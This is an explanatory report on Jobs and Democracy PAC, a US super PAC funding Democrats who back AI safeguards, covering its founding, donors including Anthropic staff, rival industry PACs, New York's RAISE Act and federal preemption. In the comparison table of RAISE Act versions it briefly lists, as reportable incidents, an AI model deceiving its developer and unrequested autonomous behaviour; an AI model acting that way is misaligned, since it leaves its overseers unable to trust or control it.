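# Jobs and Democracy PAC: the super PAC backing Democrats who favour AI safeguards

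## What Jobs and Democracy PAC is and how it was set up

Jobs and Democracy PAC is a US super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. It supports Democrats running for Congress who favour AI safeguards, meaning legal duties on AI developers, such as publishing safety plans and reporting incidents. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, leads it. Carson and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, set it up in late 2025 as part of the Public First network, which consists of a nonprofit called Public First Action and three super PACs. They wanted to counter Leading the Future, a richer super PAC network funded mainly by AI investors and the president of OpenAI.

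The PAC grew quickly, raising $20.74 million by 30 September 2026, when it had $670,390 left. As of 1 December 2026, it had spent $18.49 million for and against candidates, according to the *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* from Transformer, a publication on the politics of AI. About four-fifths of that went to support one candidate, Alex Bores, in a Democratic primary in New York.

### What the law allows and what it makes public

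American law caps what a person may give directly to a candidate for Congress. Super PACs grew out of two 2010 court rulings on spending that candidates don't control. In *Citizens United*, the Supreme Court lifted a ban on corporations and unions paying for their own messages for or against candidates, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The State of Campaign Finance Policy* (2025). A lower court then ruled in *SpeechNow* that donors could give unlimited amounts to fund such messages. The courts reasoned that money outside a candidate's control cannot corrupt the candidate, but campaign finance reformers have disputed this ever since.

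A super PAC may therefore take any amount from individuals, corporations, unions and other political committees, according to *Contributions to Super PACs and Hybrid PACs*, a guide from the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which collects and publishes campaign finance reports. But super PACs may not accept money from federal contractors or foreign nationals, or contribute to candidates or party committees, according to *PACs, Super PACs and More*, a guide from Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for tighter rules. They must also register with the FEC, keep records and report their donors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections*.

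A super PAC mostly makes independent expenditures, meaning it pays for ads and other messages that openly support or oppose a candidate, without coordinating with any campaign. Once this spending on a race reaches $10,000, the committee has 48 hours to report it. In the last 20 days before an election, the threshold drops to $1,000 and the deadline to 24 hours. In a report filed on 24 April 2026, Jobs and Democracy PAC listed $18,000 for producing an ad and $57,720 for placing it online, both dated 22 April and in support of Brian Poindexter in Ohio's seventh House district. It also had to give the name and street address of the firm it hired, Bryson Gillette of Santa Barbara, California.

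On 1 July 2026 an FEC analyst wrote to the PAC about its report for 1 April to 3 June, raising, among other things, the timing of its 48-hour reports. The treasurer, Jorge Badillo, acknowledged the concern in Jobs and Democracy PAC's *Response to Request for Additional Information* (2026) and promised new procedures for staff and vendors. He blamed the FEC's filing software for two other discrepancies. Donated production work on an ad for one candidate appeared in a 24-hour report but not in the later list of independent expenditures, while an ad purchase that the vendor had refunded stayed on that list. Such discrepancies help explain why two careful counts of the PAC's spending can differ slightly.

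Public First Action works under looser rules. It is a 501(c)(4), or "social welfare" organisation under the tax code. It may lobby and run ads about issues, and it may do some election work as long as that is not its main activity. It generally does not have to name its donors publicly. The Congressional Research Service noted in 2018 that incorporated tax-exempt groups have some disclosure duties, but these mainly concern election ads that a group buys itself.

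A 501(c)(4) can give unlimited amounts to a super PAC. The super PAC reports the nonprofit as its donor, but the public usually can't find out who funded the nonprofit. Critics call this "dark money", a term that Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) applies to groups that spend on elections without disclosing where the money came from.

Jobs and Democracy PAC got most of its money from two sister organisations. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, used FEC filings to trace $15.4 million to Public First Action. Another $4 million came from Public First PAC, the network's bipartisan super PAC. Together they supplied roughly 94 per cent of the money Jobs and Democracy PAC had raised by the end of September, based on the total in Transformer's tracker.

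The money is much easier to trace through one route than the other. Public First PAC has to publish its donors. Citation Needed's *Public First*, another tracker, had counted $4.9 million in receipts for it, of which only $1 million came from the nonprofit, so most of what it passed on can be traced to named people. There is no donor list for the $15.4 million, which makes up about three-quarters of Jobs and Democracy PAC's money. The only donors known to be behind it are those who chose to announce themselves, as the AI company Anthropic did.

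### Fairshake and Leading the Future

The idea of a single-industry super PAC that backs both parties came from the cryptocurrency industry. Crypto companies and investors created Fairshake in 2023, and it and its affiliates spent more than $130 million in the 2024 elections. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the method as building up a very large fund, using it to punish candidates who oppose the industry's preferred rules, and spending generously on allies and possible allies in either party. Fairshake used a main committee, a second for Republican primaries and a third for Democratic primaries.

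Fairshake's reputation rests on a few races. It spent $10 million against Katie Porter, who lost a Democratic Senate primary in California, and helped unseat Sherrod Brown, an Ohio senator sceptical of crypto, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push*. NOTUS's *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms* adds that two Democrats it supported, Elissa Slotkin and Ruben Gallego, won Senate seats and then voted for a landmark cryptocurrency law. It is hard to say how far the money decided any of this. Brown, for example, was running in a state that Donald Trump carried comfortably. But the method depends on politicians thinking the money might be decisive, whether or not it is.

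Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with about $100 million and was openly modelled on Fairshake. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which had been among Fairshake's largest donors, and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. One of its two leaders, Josh Vlasto, was a Fairshake spokesman who had earlier worked for the Democrats Chuck Schumer and Andrew Cuomo. The other, Zac Moffatt, had been digital director of Mitt Romney's presidential campaign. The launch came after the Senate rejected a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws earlier that year. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI had both supported the moratorium.

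The new network also copied Fairshake's division by party. Leading the Future is itself a super PAC, but Koltai found that it mainly passes money to other groups. By the start of November 2026, it had paid out about $52 million, including $20 million to Think Big, which addresses Democratic voters, and $20 million to American Mission, which addresses Republicans.

### The founding of the Public First network

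Carson and Stewart announced their response on Tuesday 25 November 2025. In a press release quoted by The Hill and then by Slashdot's *Two Former US Congressmen Announce Fundraising for Candidates Supporting AI Regulation*, they set a fundraising target of $50 million and promised separate Republican and Democratic super PACs. The money would go to candidates who would stand up to those trying to "buy their way out of sensible AI regulation". The pair also launched a nonprofit to educate the public about AI and promote their policies, according to Built In's *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026*.

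At the launch, "Public First" referred to the nonprofit now called Public First Action. Public First PAC is a third super PAC, set up a little later, that may support either party.

The Republican committee, Defending Our Values, registered with the FEC on 25 November, the day of the announcement, according to Citation Needed, and Public First PAC followed on 12 December. Jobs and Democracy PAC almost certainly registered within hours of Defending Our Values, on 25 November or just before. The FEC issues committee numbers in sequence, and Jobs and Democracy PAC's number is sixteen below that of Defending Our Values. Between 25 November and 12 December, the sequence advanced by more than 2,100, well over a hundred a day.

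| Super PAC | Supports | FEC number | Registered | Received from Public First Action (Koltai) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs and Democracy PAC | Democrats | C00928374 | about 25 November 2025 | $15.4 million |
| Defending Our Values | Republicans | C00928390 | 25 November 2025 | $7.9 million |
| Public First PAC | Both parties | C00930503 | 12 December 2025 | $1 million |

Carson runs the Democratic committee and Stewart the Republican one, according to Citation Needed, and the two lead Public First Action together. The super PACs are formally separate, with their own filings and accounts, but Public First Action pays for most of their work, so Carson and Stewart largely decide how the money is split between the parties. So far the split has favoured Democrats by about two to one. Public First PAC favoured them more heavily, giving $4 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC and $300,000 to Defending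 Our Values.

Carson, a lawyer, served in the House of Representatives from 2001 to 2005 and lost a Senate race in Oklahoma in 2004. Under President Obama, he was the Army's general counsel, then its under secretary, and for a year acting under secretary of defense for personnel. He stepped down as president of the University of Tulsa in May 2025 to focus on Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy group he had co-founded the year before.

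Stewart spent 14 years as an Air Force pilot, ran a consulting firm and represented Utah in the House from 2013 until he resigned in 2023 to care for his ill wife. In Congress he consistently defended Trump, which presumably gives him access to Republicans whom Carson can't reach.

### Why there is one PAC for each party

Stewart said at the launch that oversight of AI "isn't a partisan issue", and a single bipartisan committee would have suited that message better. The founders seem to have decided against one because federal law requires campaign ads to say who paid for them. If the same committee also helped Trump's allies, a rival in a Democratic primary could look it up and use that against the candidate it backed. Anyone who looks up Jobs and Democracy PAC will find that it has supported five Democrats and opposed one Republican.

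Separate committees can also tailor their ads to each party's voters. Koltai examined more than 300 online video ad campaigns and found that the network's ads were friendly or hostile to Trump depending on which voters they targeted. Her Texas examples, neither of which mentions AI, are an ad from Defending Our Values for the Republican Carlos De La Cruz and one from Jobs and Democracy PAC for the Democrat Colin Allred. Leading the Future's committees did the same, praising a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior" and a Utah Democrat for fighting back against MAGA.

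Copying Fairshake would explain the structure nearly as well, since Fairshake had already shown that it worked. Either way, the structure makes the ads less candid, because a voter who sees one doesn't learn that AI policy is the reason for it or that the same nonprofit is paying for opposite messages elsewhere.

### What people expected of it

Daniel Eth, who writes a newsletter on AI politics, had expected the AI industry to become roughly as politically dominant as crypto unless something changed. Soon after the announcement, Eth argued in *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape* that the new network could hold off Leading the Future, and that the two networks together might even strengthen the side that wanted regulation.

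Part of the argument was that campaign spending has diminishing returns. The first money spent in a primary makes an unknown candidate known, while later money is spent on changing minds, which is harder, so a network with half the budget should have more than half the effect. The other main argument was that polls showed voters wanted more regulation. Politicians face a difficult choice when all the large donors oppose what voters want, but they can side with the voters if there are large donors on both sides. Eth also expected the fight to make AI a more prominent issue, and thought politicians would be more surprised by serious opposition to the industry than by industry money, which they had always known might come.

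The point about diminishing returns holds only if a network spreads its money across races. Jobs and Democracy PAC put most of its money into one race, where the last few million presumably bought much less than the first.

Carson made a similar forecast in early 2026. He told NOTUS that his side had $50 million and 85 per cent of public sentiment, while the other side had $100 million and 15 per cent, and he thought his side would win. The percentages were rhetorical, but a Gallup poll had found that 80 per cent of Americans favoured AI safety even if it slowed progress. People who tell a pollster they favour AI safety may not choose a candidate on that basis, however. Carson's stated goal was more modest. He wanted candidates to feel that they could raise AI policy without being destroyed for it.

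Early fundraising forecasts were too low. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that Carson put the nonprofit's cash at more than $50 million in April 2026. By 30 June, Public First Action said it had raised over $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Koltai found only about $24 million in transfers to the super PACs, and a 501(c)(4) does not have to publish a running account of what it does with the rest.

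## What the PAC and its opponents want from AI law

Many of the two networks' campaign ads leave AI out, so they are a poor guide to what either network wants from AI law. A questionnaire that Public First Action announced in February 2026 is a better guide to what the Public First network wants. The group asked candidates for the House, the Senate, governor and state attorney general for their positions on transparency, protecting children and AI's effects on the workforce, according to Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate*. It also asked about national security risks, whistleblower protections, and how federal and state policymakers should divide the work of governing AI.

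### What the Public First network wants

The network believes that advanced AI could be catastrophic. According to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to the groups trying to shape AI policy, the network concludes from this that AI companies need binding rules now and that both parties have to take responsibility for the issue. Carson listed a broader set of concerns at the launch, promising to guard against "risks to our children, jobs, national security, and humanity" (quoted in Built In).

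Frontier developers, the few companies that train the most powerful models, would have to publish safety plans and report incidents. Public First Action's first ad supported the Kids Online Safety Act, a bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. On national security, Defending Our Values spent roughly $250,000 backing Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, who wants to restrict foreign adversaries' access to AI chips. Carson's policy group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, goes into more detail in *Our Priorities*. It wants tighter export controls on advanced chips and on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It also wants to make US cloud companies check who their customers are, so that buyers who can't get the chips can't rent them instead.

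The network's position on preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject, is conditional. Anthropic described Public First Action as opposing "federal efforts to freeze state progress without adequate federal safeguards", according to WYSU (2026), a public radio station. Carson went further in July, saying in CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) that preemption is "a natural part of our constitutional order" if Washington can come up with a "comprehensive federal approach". The Tennessee ad also supported Blackburn's TRUMP America AI Act, which would write into law the national framework the president called for in an executive order aimed at state AI laws. So the network is willing to promote such a bill, at least when it comes from a Republican it wants as an ally. Much of the dispute is over what counts as "adequate"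 or "comprehensive", since neither word has a fixed meaning.

The network also argues that legislators who sponsor AI bills risk millions of dollars in attack ads and that, as with Fairshake, one defeat can deter many others. When Carson announced the $80 million in June 2026, he promised to defend these legislators, saying that "no elected official will stand alone when they back AI safeguards", according to Axios.

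If legislators believe the promise, the network won't have to spend much to keep it. But a legislator who gets the money and loses anyway is still a warning to others. Jobs and Democracy PAC is also limited in how far it can keep the promise, because it spends on races for Congress, while state legislatures have passed the main American laws on frontier AI. It can help a state legislator only once that person runs for Congress, as Alex Bores did.

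### Leading the Future's case for one national law

In November 2025, Leading the Future's heads, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, attacked New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which puts safety and incident-reporting duties on large AI developers. In a statement quoted in Newsio's *AI industry backed super PAC targets New York Democrat in opening shot* (2025), they called the act an example of "patchwork, uninformed, and bureaucratic state laws" that would slow American progress and help China win the race for AI leadership. They wanted "one clear and consistent national regulatory framework" instead.

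A developer trains a model once and then offers it in every state, so it can't easily follow one set of rules in New York and another in California. In practice it has to follow the strictest rules, which lets one large state set rules for the whole country. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Investing in AI and Beating China in the AI Race* made this argument against state laws in 2025. Small companies may suffer most because they have fewer lawyers. The American Innovators Network's *AIN Statement on RAISE Act* welcomed the New York governor's changes to the act but still raised concerns about a growing patchwork of rules for small developers to navigate.

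Leading the Future has always accepted that AI needs some rules. In Axios' *Scoop*, Vlasto said that the framework should create jobs, win the race against China and protect "the safety of kids, users and communities". The three Democrats the network endorsed that day, Val Hoyle, Rob Menendez and Ritchie Torres, had all said that AI needs regulation. But Vlasto listed goals without specifying any duties, so supporters of almost any federal law could claim that it meets them.

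Leading the Future and the Public First network both want the United States to stay ahead of China in AI, but they disagree about whether safety requirements would slow American companies enough to matter. Jesse Hunt, a spokesperson for Leading the Future, told NOTUS that groups on the other side "want to open the door for China to dominate artificial intelligence". That claim is hard to reconcile with the Public First network's support for tighter controls on the chips that Chinese developers need.

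### Making AI money a liability

Two newer super PACs focus less on the wording of bills. Guardrails Alliance launched in June 2026 with money from tech employees, labour unions and parents, according to The Next Web's *A $5M tech-worker PAC is taking on Big Tech’s $100M war chest* (2026). The group says its goal is to "make AI money politically toxic". Tomorrow Together followed in September under Rob Flaherty, who had worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, and Karthik Ganapathy. Gage describes both groups as populists who think the problem is who controls AI, not the technology itself.

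Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together spend against politicians who have sided with the AI industry or accepted its help. In October, Guardrails Alliance announced $1.2 million in ads against three candidates whom Leading the Future had backed (Curi, 2026, *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*). They were Aaron Flint, a Republican in Montana; Jay Feely, a Republican in Arizona; and Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from California. Tomorrow Together put $4 million into ads against four House Republicans for siding with the industry (Raw Story, 2026, *Democrats target four Republicans over 'nitroglycerin' issue that 'voters hate'*). It then spent another $2.5 million against two Republican senators, Jon Husted of Ohio and Roger Marshall of Kansas (Gold, 2026, *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans*).

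Jobs and Democracy PAC, by contrast, spends nearly all its money supporting candidates. Attacking is cheaper if it works, because the next ad can cite any money that Leading the Future gives a candidate. Attacks may also put pressure on donors. Curi reports that OpenAI's Greg Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation from Leading the Future after tech workers objected.

Democrats who attack industry-backed members of their own party could help elect Republicans who are less inclined to regulate. That risk didn't arise with Gomez, whose opponent was a democratic socialist. It applies more to the Public First network. In Florida's 25th district, Leading the Future backed the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, while Defending Our Values backed the Republican, Scott Singer. Whatever Singer's views on AI, he would have added a seat to a party whose House majority leader, Steve Scalise, told CNBC that overriding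 state laws would be "the foundation of anything we do". The network accepts this risk because it wants both parties to take up AI safeguards. Tomorrow Together wants Democrats to be the party that stands up to AI money, and the more it succeeds, the harder it becomes to recruit Republicans.

### What changed in the RAISE Act

The RAISE Act best shows how far the two large networks disagree, because Leading the Future opposed one version and supports another. State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Bores, then a member of the State Assembly, sponsored the bill, and the legislature passed it in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed replacing it with a nearly word-for-word copy of California's SB 53, a weaker law, according to City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). After negotiations, she signed the bill on 19 December on condition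 that lawmakers rewrite it in the new year. She signed the rewritten version on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

The table compares the bill as passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), with the rewritten act, Senate bill S. 8828.

| | Bill as passed, June 2025 | Act as rewritten, March 2026 |
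|---|---|---|
| Large developers | Over $100 million spent on computing to train frontier models | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Releasing a model | No release if it would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban, but a public report on the model, including its catastrophic risks |
| Incidents to report | Theft of model weights, failed controls, unauthorised use or unrequested autonomous behaviour, if they show an increased risk of critical harm | Theft of weights or loss of control that causes death or injury, other catastrophic harm, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk |
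| Deadline for reports | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Who receives reports | Attorney general and homeland security division | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Takes effect | 90 days after becoming law | 1 January 2027 |

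The sponsors treated the 72-hour reporting deadline as a victory, and it was one compared with Hochul's opening offer, which allowed 15 days, as in California, and required reports only on incidents that had definitely happened. Under the final act, a reasonable belief that an incident has happened is enough. But the final act covers fewer incidents. The bill as passed would have required a report on the theft of a model's weights whenever it showed an increased risk of critical harm. Under the final act, the theft itself counts only if it results in death or injury, so the state may not hear of a stolen model until someone has used it to hurt people.

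The definition of a large developer also changed, from a test based on spending on computing to one based on revenue. City & State New York points out that many AI companies raise millions or billions from investors while earning little or nothing, and that Chinese developers generally have lower revenues. The original test would have covered more of these companies. Those still covered face small fines, at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a first violation.

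The rewrite also added duties for large developers. They must give the new office a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks they find in models they use internally, and they must comply with their own published safety plans. The office can write further rules. The law firm Cooley says New York dropped annual audits and whistleblower protections, but neither was in the bill the legislature passed.

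Vlasto cited Leading the Future's support for the final act as evidence that the network doesn't oppose state laws as such. CNBC attributes the network's roughly $8 million campaign against Bores largely to his push for the stronger version. Part of the explanation may be that the rewriting brought New York into line with California and so reduced the patchwork of state laws. Tech:NYC (2025), which speaks for the city's tech industry, welcomed the signed act for that reason. But Leading the Future accepts the final act even though it still differs from California's on deadlines, repeat fines and the new office's powers, so this can't be the whole explanation. The rewriting also removed the ban on unsafe releases, the broad list of incidents and the larger fines. The network seems willing to accept a state law that makes companies disclose what they are doing, but not one that could stop a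 release or make a violation expensive.

The objection about startups doesn't apply well to either version of the RAISE Act. The first covered only developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing. Under the second, smaller companies that train frontier models must publish basic information and report incidents, but the main fines apply only to large companies. The patchwork argument is stronger against broad state laws on how businesses use AI than against this one.

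### The fight over preemption

A federal law could still override the RAISE Act, and Republican leaders have tried several times to pass one. The ten-year moratorium was part of Trump's tax and spending bill until the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July 2025. Later that year Scalise tried and failed to add preemption to the annual defence bill. Third Way, a centre-left think tank, objected in its *Statement on Republican Efforts to Block State AI Laws* to removing state protections "without anything to replace them". But it was willing to end the patchwork of state laws on AI developers as part of a federal safety law, which is close to Carson's position.

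In December 2025, Trump issued an executive order calling for a "minimally burdensome" national framework and directing White House officials to draft recommendations for Congress, according to the National Governors Association's *In Summary*. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week later. In March 2026, the White House published its recommendations, asking Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens", according to the R Street Institute's *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework*.

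Carson called the proposal "Mad Max for the AI industry". According to MacKenzie in *White House Proposes Framework to Preempt State AI Laws*, a press release from Carson's policy group, the White House also proposed letting companies test products in a "sandbox" exempt from federal regulations, and urged Congress not to create "open-ended" liability for harm to children. The Public First network had said it opposed this kind of preemption, which would remove state rules and replace them with few federal duties.

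Congress then moved closer to the network's position. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a national framework that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. By July, Ted Lieu, a Democrat who co-chairs a House commission on AI, had told CNBC there was "definitely bipartisan disapproval of preempting with nothing".

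By early December, members of Congress had put forward three serious bills on frontier AI, and none of them would override stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls that a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people.

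All three would let the government block dangerous models. New York had dropped a weaker version of that idea a year earlier. None of the three is law yet, and the SAFE AI Act has only one Republican backer. Obernolte, who co-led the original FRONTIER Act, has not formally joined the new one. If Republicans ask for preemption in return for their votes, the Public First network will have to decide whether a federal law is comprehensive enough to justify giving up state laws.

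## Who pays for the PAC and whose interests it serves

That decision will fall largely to Carson and Stewart, but their donors will have views on it too. The best-known donor is Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and competes with OpenAI. It gave Public First Action $40 million in 2026, on condition that the group spend none of the money on elections. Critics say the network serves Anthropic's interests anyway.

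### The PAC's receipts

| Source | Amount to 30 September 2026 | Original donors public? |
|---|---|---|
| Public First Action, listed under two versions of its name | $15.4 million | No |
| Public First PAC | $4.05 million | Mostly |
| Six individuals | $237,000 | Yes |
| Stronger Together Pa, a political committee | $13,500 | Not from this PAC's filings |
| Bryson Gillette, the PAC's advertising firm | $979,408 | Almost certainly a refund |
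| Other receipts | about $60,000 | Unclear |
| Total | $20.74 million | |

The donations listed in Transformer's tracker add up to about $1 million less than the total raised, but most of the difference doesn't seem to be donations. The PAC received $979,408 on 31 March 2026 from Bryson Gillette, the firm that makes and places its ads, according to FEC records. An advertising firm has little reason to give a client nearly $1 million, so this was probably a refund for ads that never ran. When the PAC was refunded for the ad purchase that its treasurer had to explain to the FEC, it also recorded that money as a receipt. Smaller refunds and minor gifts could easily account for the remaining $60,000.

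Excluding the refund, the PAC had received about $19.8 million in gifts, 98 per cent of it from its two sister organisations and 78 per cent from Public First Action alone. The nonprofit also gave $1 million to Public First PAC, but exactly how much of that reached Jobs and Democracy PAC is unknown. If all of it did, 83 per cent of the PAC's gift money would have undisclosed original donors. The post-election report, which was due on 3 December, should cover any gifts since September.

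Leading the Future's main super PAC is more open about its money. In the first quarter of 2026 it raised $25 million, all from Andreessen Horowitz and the firm's two founders, according to Axios. A voter could therefore find out more about who was paying for the attacks on Alex Bores than about who was paying to defend him. That is awkward for a network whose main demand of AI companies is transparency. Supporters of donor privacy would reply that people who work in the AI industry, or do business with it, may have good reason not to put their names to a campaign to regulate it.

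### The donors with names

Public First PAC has bought no ads of its own. Apart from the nonprofit's $1 million, nearly all the money it had raised by the end of September came from nine people. Six of them work at Anthropic and gave a total of $3.15 million, according to Transformer. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Peter Lofgren, a member of the technical staff, gave $1 million each. Also at Anthropic, Shauna Kravec gave $500,000, Jan Leike $400,000 and Nicholas Joseph $250,000. The largest donors outside Anthropic were Michael Cohen of the University of California, who gave $500,000, and Kate Woolverton of Google DeepMind, who gave $250,000.

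Public First began April with about $446,000, according to its *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026). Amodei's $1 million arrived on 4 May, and no other large gift came until June. Between 22 May and 3 June, Public First sent Jobs and Democracy PAC $1.3 million in three instalments. At least $850,000 of that must have come from Amodei's gift.

From 8 to 11 June, five employees of Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave the committee another $2.4 million. On 12 June, eleven days before the New York primary, it sent $2 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, which was then spending mostly on Bores.

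Public First PAC filed the report listing these gifts on 15 July, more than three weeks after the primary. A New Yorker checking FEC records before voting would have seen that Jobs and Democracy PAC had received money from a committee called Public First, but not that Amodei was one of the people behind it. The delay was legal because the committee reports quarterly, but it made even the traceable part of the money hard to trace before the primary.

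The nonprofit transferred nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC in the second quarter, about three times as much as Public First PAC did, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*.

A few people gave to Jobs and Democracy PAC directly. Leike gave $100,000, Girish Sastry $75,000, Todor Markov $50,000 and Steven Adler $10,000. Leike, Sastry and Adler had all worked at OpenAI, and Leike left in 2024, publicly complaining that the company was neglecting safety. On the day of his donation, Leike also gave $100,000 to Defending Our Values, the PAC's Republican counterpart. That suggests he wanted to support a position on AI and didn't much mind which party adopted it.

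If the money leaving Public First PAC came from its donors in proportion to what they gave, Anthropic's staff supplied about $2.7 million of the contributions to Jobs and Democracy PAC. That is about 14 per cent of all contributions to the PAC, but more than three-quarters of the money traceable to named people.

### What Anthropic gave and on what terms

Anthropic (2026) announced its first $20 million for Public First Action on 12 February. It said the nonprofit would support public education about AI and promote safeguards, and that opposing organisations had received "vast resources". The announcement mentioned no restriction on election spending.

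Some early coverage treated the gift as campaign money. Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* (2026) opened by saying the company would spend the money backing candidates who favoured regulation. A week later, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) described Jobs and Democracy PAC itself as backed by Anthropic.

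On 21 July, Anthropic (2026) announced a second $20 million gift. It said both gifts were for the nonprofit's education and policy work and "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate". A Reuters report carried by NDTV confirms that the second gift was in addition to the first. Anthropic's account is consistent with its February announcement, which described education and policy work and did not promise money for candidates. But the company explained the condition publicly only after the New York primary, when the network had already spent millions there and many people already thought of Bores as Anthropic's candidate.

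How strict the condition is depends on what counts as influencing an election. Reuters listed Senator Marsha Blackburn, who was running for governor of Tennessee, among the candidates the nonprofit was backing. The ad promoted her bills, which a lawyer could call policy work, though a Tennessee voter might reasonably see it as a campaign ad. Nothing public shows whether Anthropic's money paid for the ad.

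The condition also applies only to the company's gifts. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026) points out that Public First PAC may spend Amodei's personal $1 million for or against any candidate. Most of that money went to a committee that was spending for or against candidates.

### Whether restricted money frees other money

A nonprofit can obey such a condition and still spend more on elections because of the gift. Suppose it has $30 million from other donors and plans to spend $20 million on education and $10 million on elections. Anthropic then gives it $20 million for education only. The nonprofit could double its education spending and leave its election budget alone. Or it could use Anthropic's money for the education work it had already planned and spend all $30 million from the other donors on elections. Anthropic's money would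 go to education in both cases, but in the second the gift would add $20 million to election spending.

Anthropic's $40 million gift could also raise the amount Public First Action is willing to spend on elections, even if none of the gift is spent on them. Under tax law, election work can't be the main activity of a 501(c)(4), so many groups keep it below half of their spending. By that rule of thumb, Public First Action had to spend at least as much on other things as the roughly $24 million it sent to its super PACs. Anthropic's gift could cover all of that other spending.

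The timing of the nonprofit's first transfers to its super PACs does not by itself show that Anthropic's donation prompted them. Citation Needed lists only one payment before Anthropic's February announcement, $50,000 in December. Between 17 and 24 February, within two weeks of the announcement, the nonprofit sent the super PACs $5.5 million, including $2.65 million for Jobs and Democracy PAC. But the network was active in North Carolina and Texas, which both held primaries on 3 March, so it would have needed money there in late February whether or not Anthropic had given any.

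The nonprofit also had enough other money to pay for every known transfer. At most $20 million of the cash Carson reported in April came from Anthropic. More than $30 million came from other people, which exceeds what the nonprofit had sent to the super PACs by November. So there is no reason to doubt that the nonprofit kept to the condition, but the condition may not have constrained it much.

How much the gift added to election spending depends on what Public First Action had planned to spend on education without it, and the nonprofit doesn't have to publish its budgets. Its 2026 tax return, which isn't due until 2027, should show how much it spent on political campaigns, but the public version won't name the donors or show what the nonprofit would have done without the gift.

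### Whether Anthropic is the chief funder

Citation Needed describes the network as "funded chiefly" by Anthropic. Anthropic is its largest known donor, but if the phrase means that Anthropic supplied most of the money, it is hard to support with the network's own figures.

Anthropic's first $20 million was less than a quarter of what Public First Action said it had raised by 30 June, and the company had given nothing more by then, according to Axios. A second gift after June raised its share to at most 40 per cent, and any donations from others since then would lower it. These totals come from the nonprofit, which benefits from appearing well funded, and outsiders cannot check them.

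People connected to Anthropic may have given money in addition to the company's own contribution. More than $60 million of the June total came from undisclosed donors, who could include the company's founders, employees and investors but could equally include people with no connection to it. The nonprofit said that $20 million had arrived in the ten days before its announcement, a period that included Bores's defeat. That was as much as Anthropic's first gift, and nobody outside the network knows who gave it. The nonprofit's organisers attributed the donations to a backlash against industry spending.

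### The charge that the PAC serves Anthropic

Molly White, an independent researcher who created the Citation Needed tracker, said in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* that the fight between the two networks "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". According to her tracker, critics suspect Anthropic of promoting rules that would help its business.

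The argument is plausible. Anthropic has built its reputation on safety and already publishes safety plans, so a law requiring them would cost it relatively little and might embarrass competitors with weaker ones. A company that helps elect legislators can also expect them to listen when they write the details. Michael Beckel of Issue One, a group that wants less money in politics, told Michigan Public that such spending helps decide "who is at the table". Anthropic also pays for access through lobbying, on which it spent $1.56 million in the first quarter of 2026, more than four times as much as a year earlier.

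Some of the policies Anthropic supports would clearly help it commercially. Its July announcement called for tighter controls on exports of advanced chips and for measures against distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on the outputs of a better one. Anthropic argued for both on national security grounds and may well be right, but both would also hinder its Chinese competitors.

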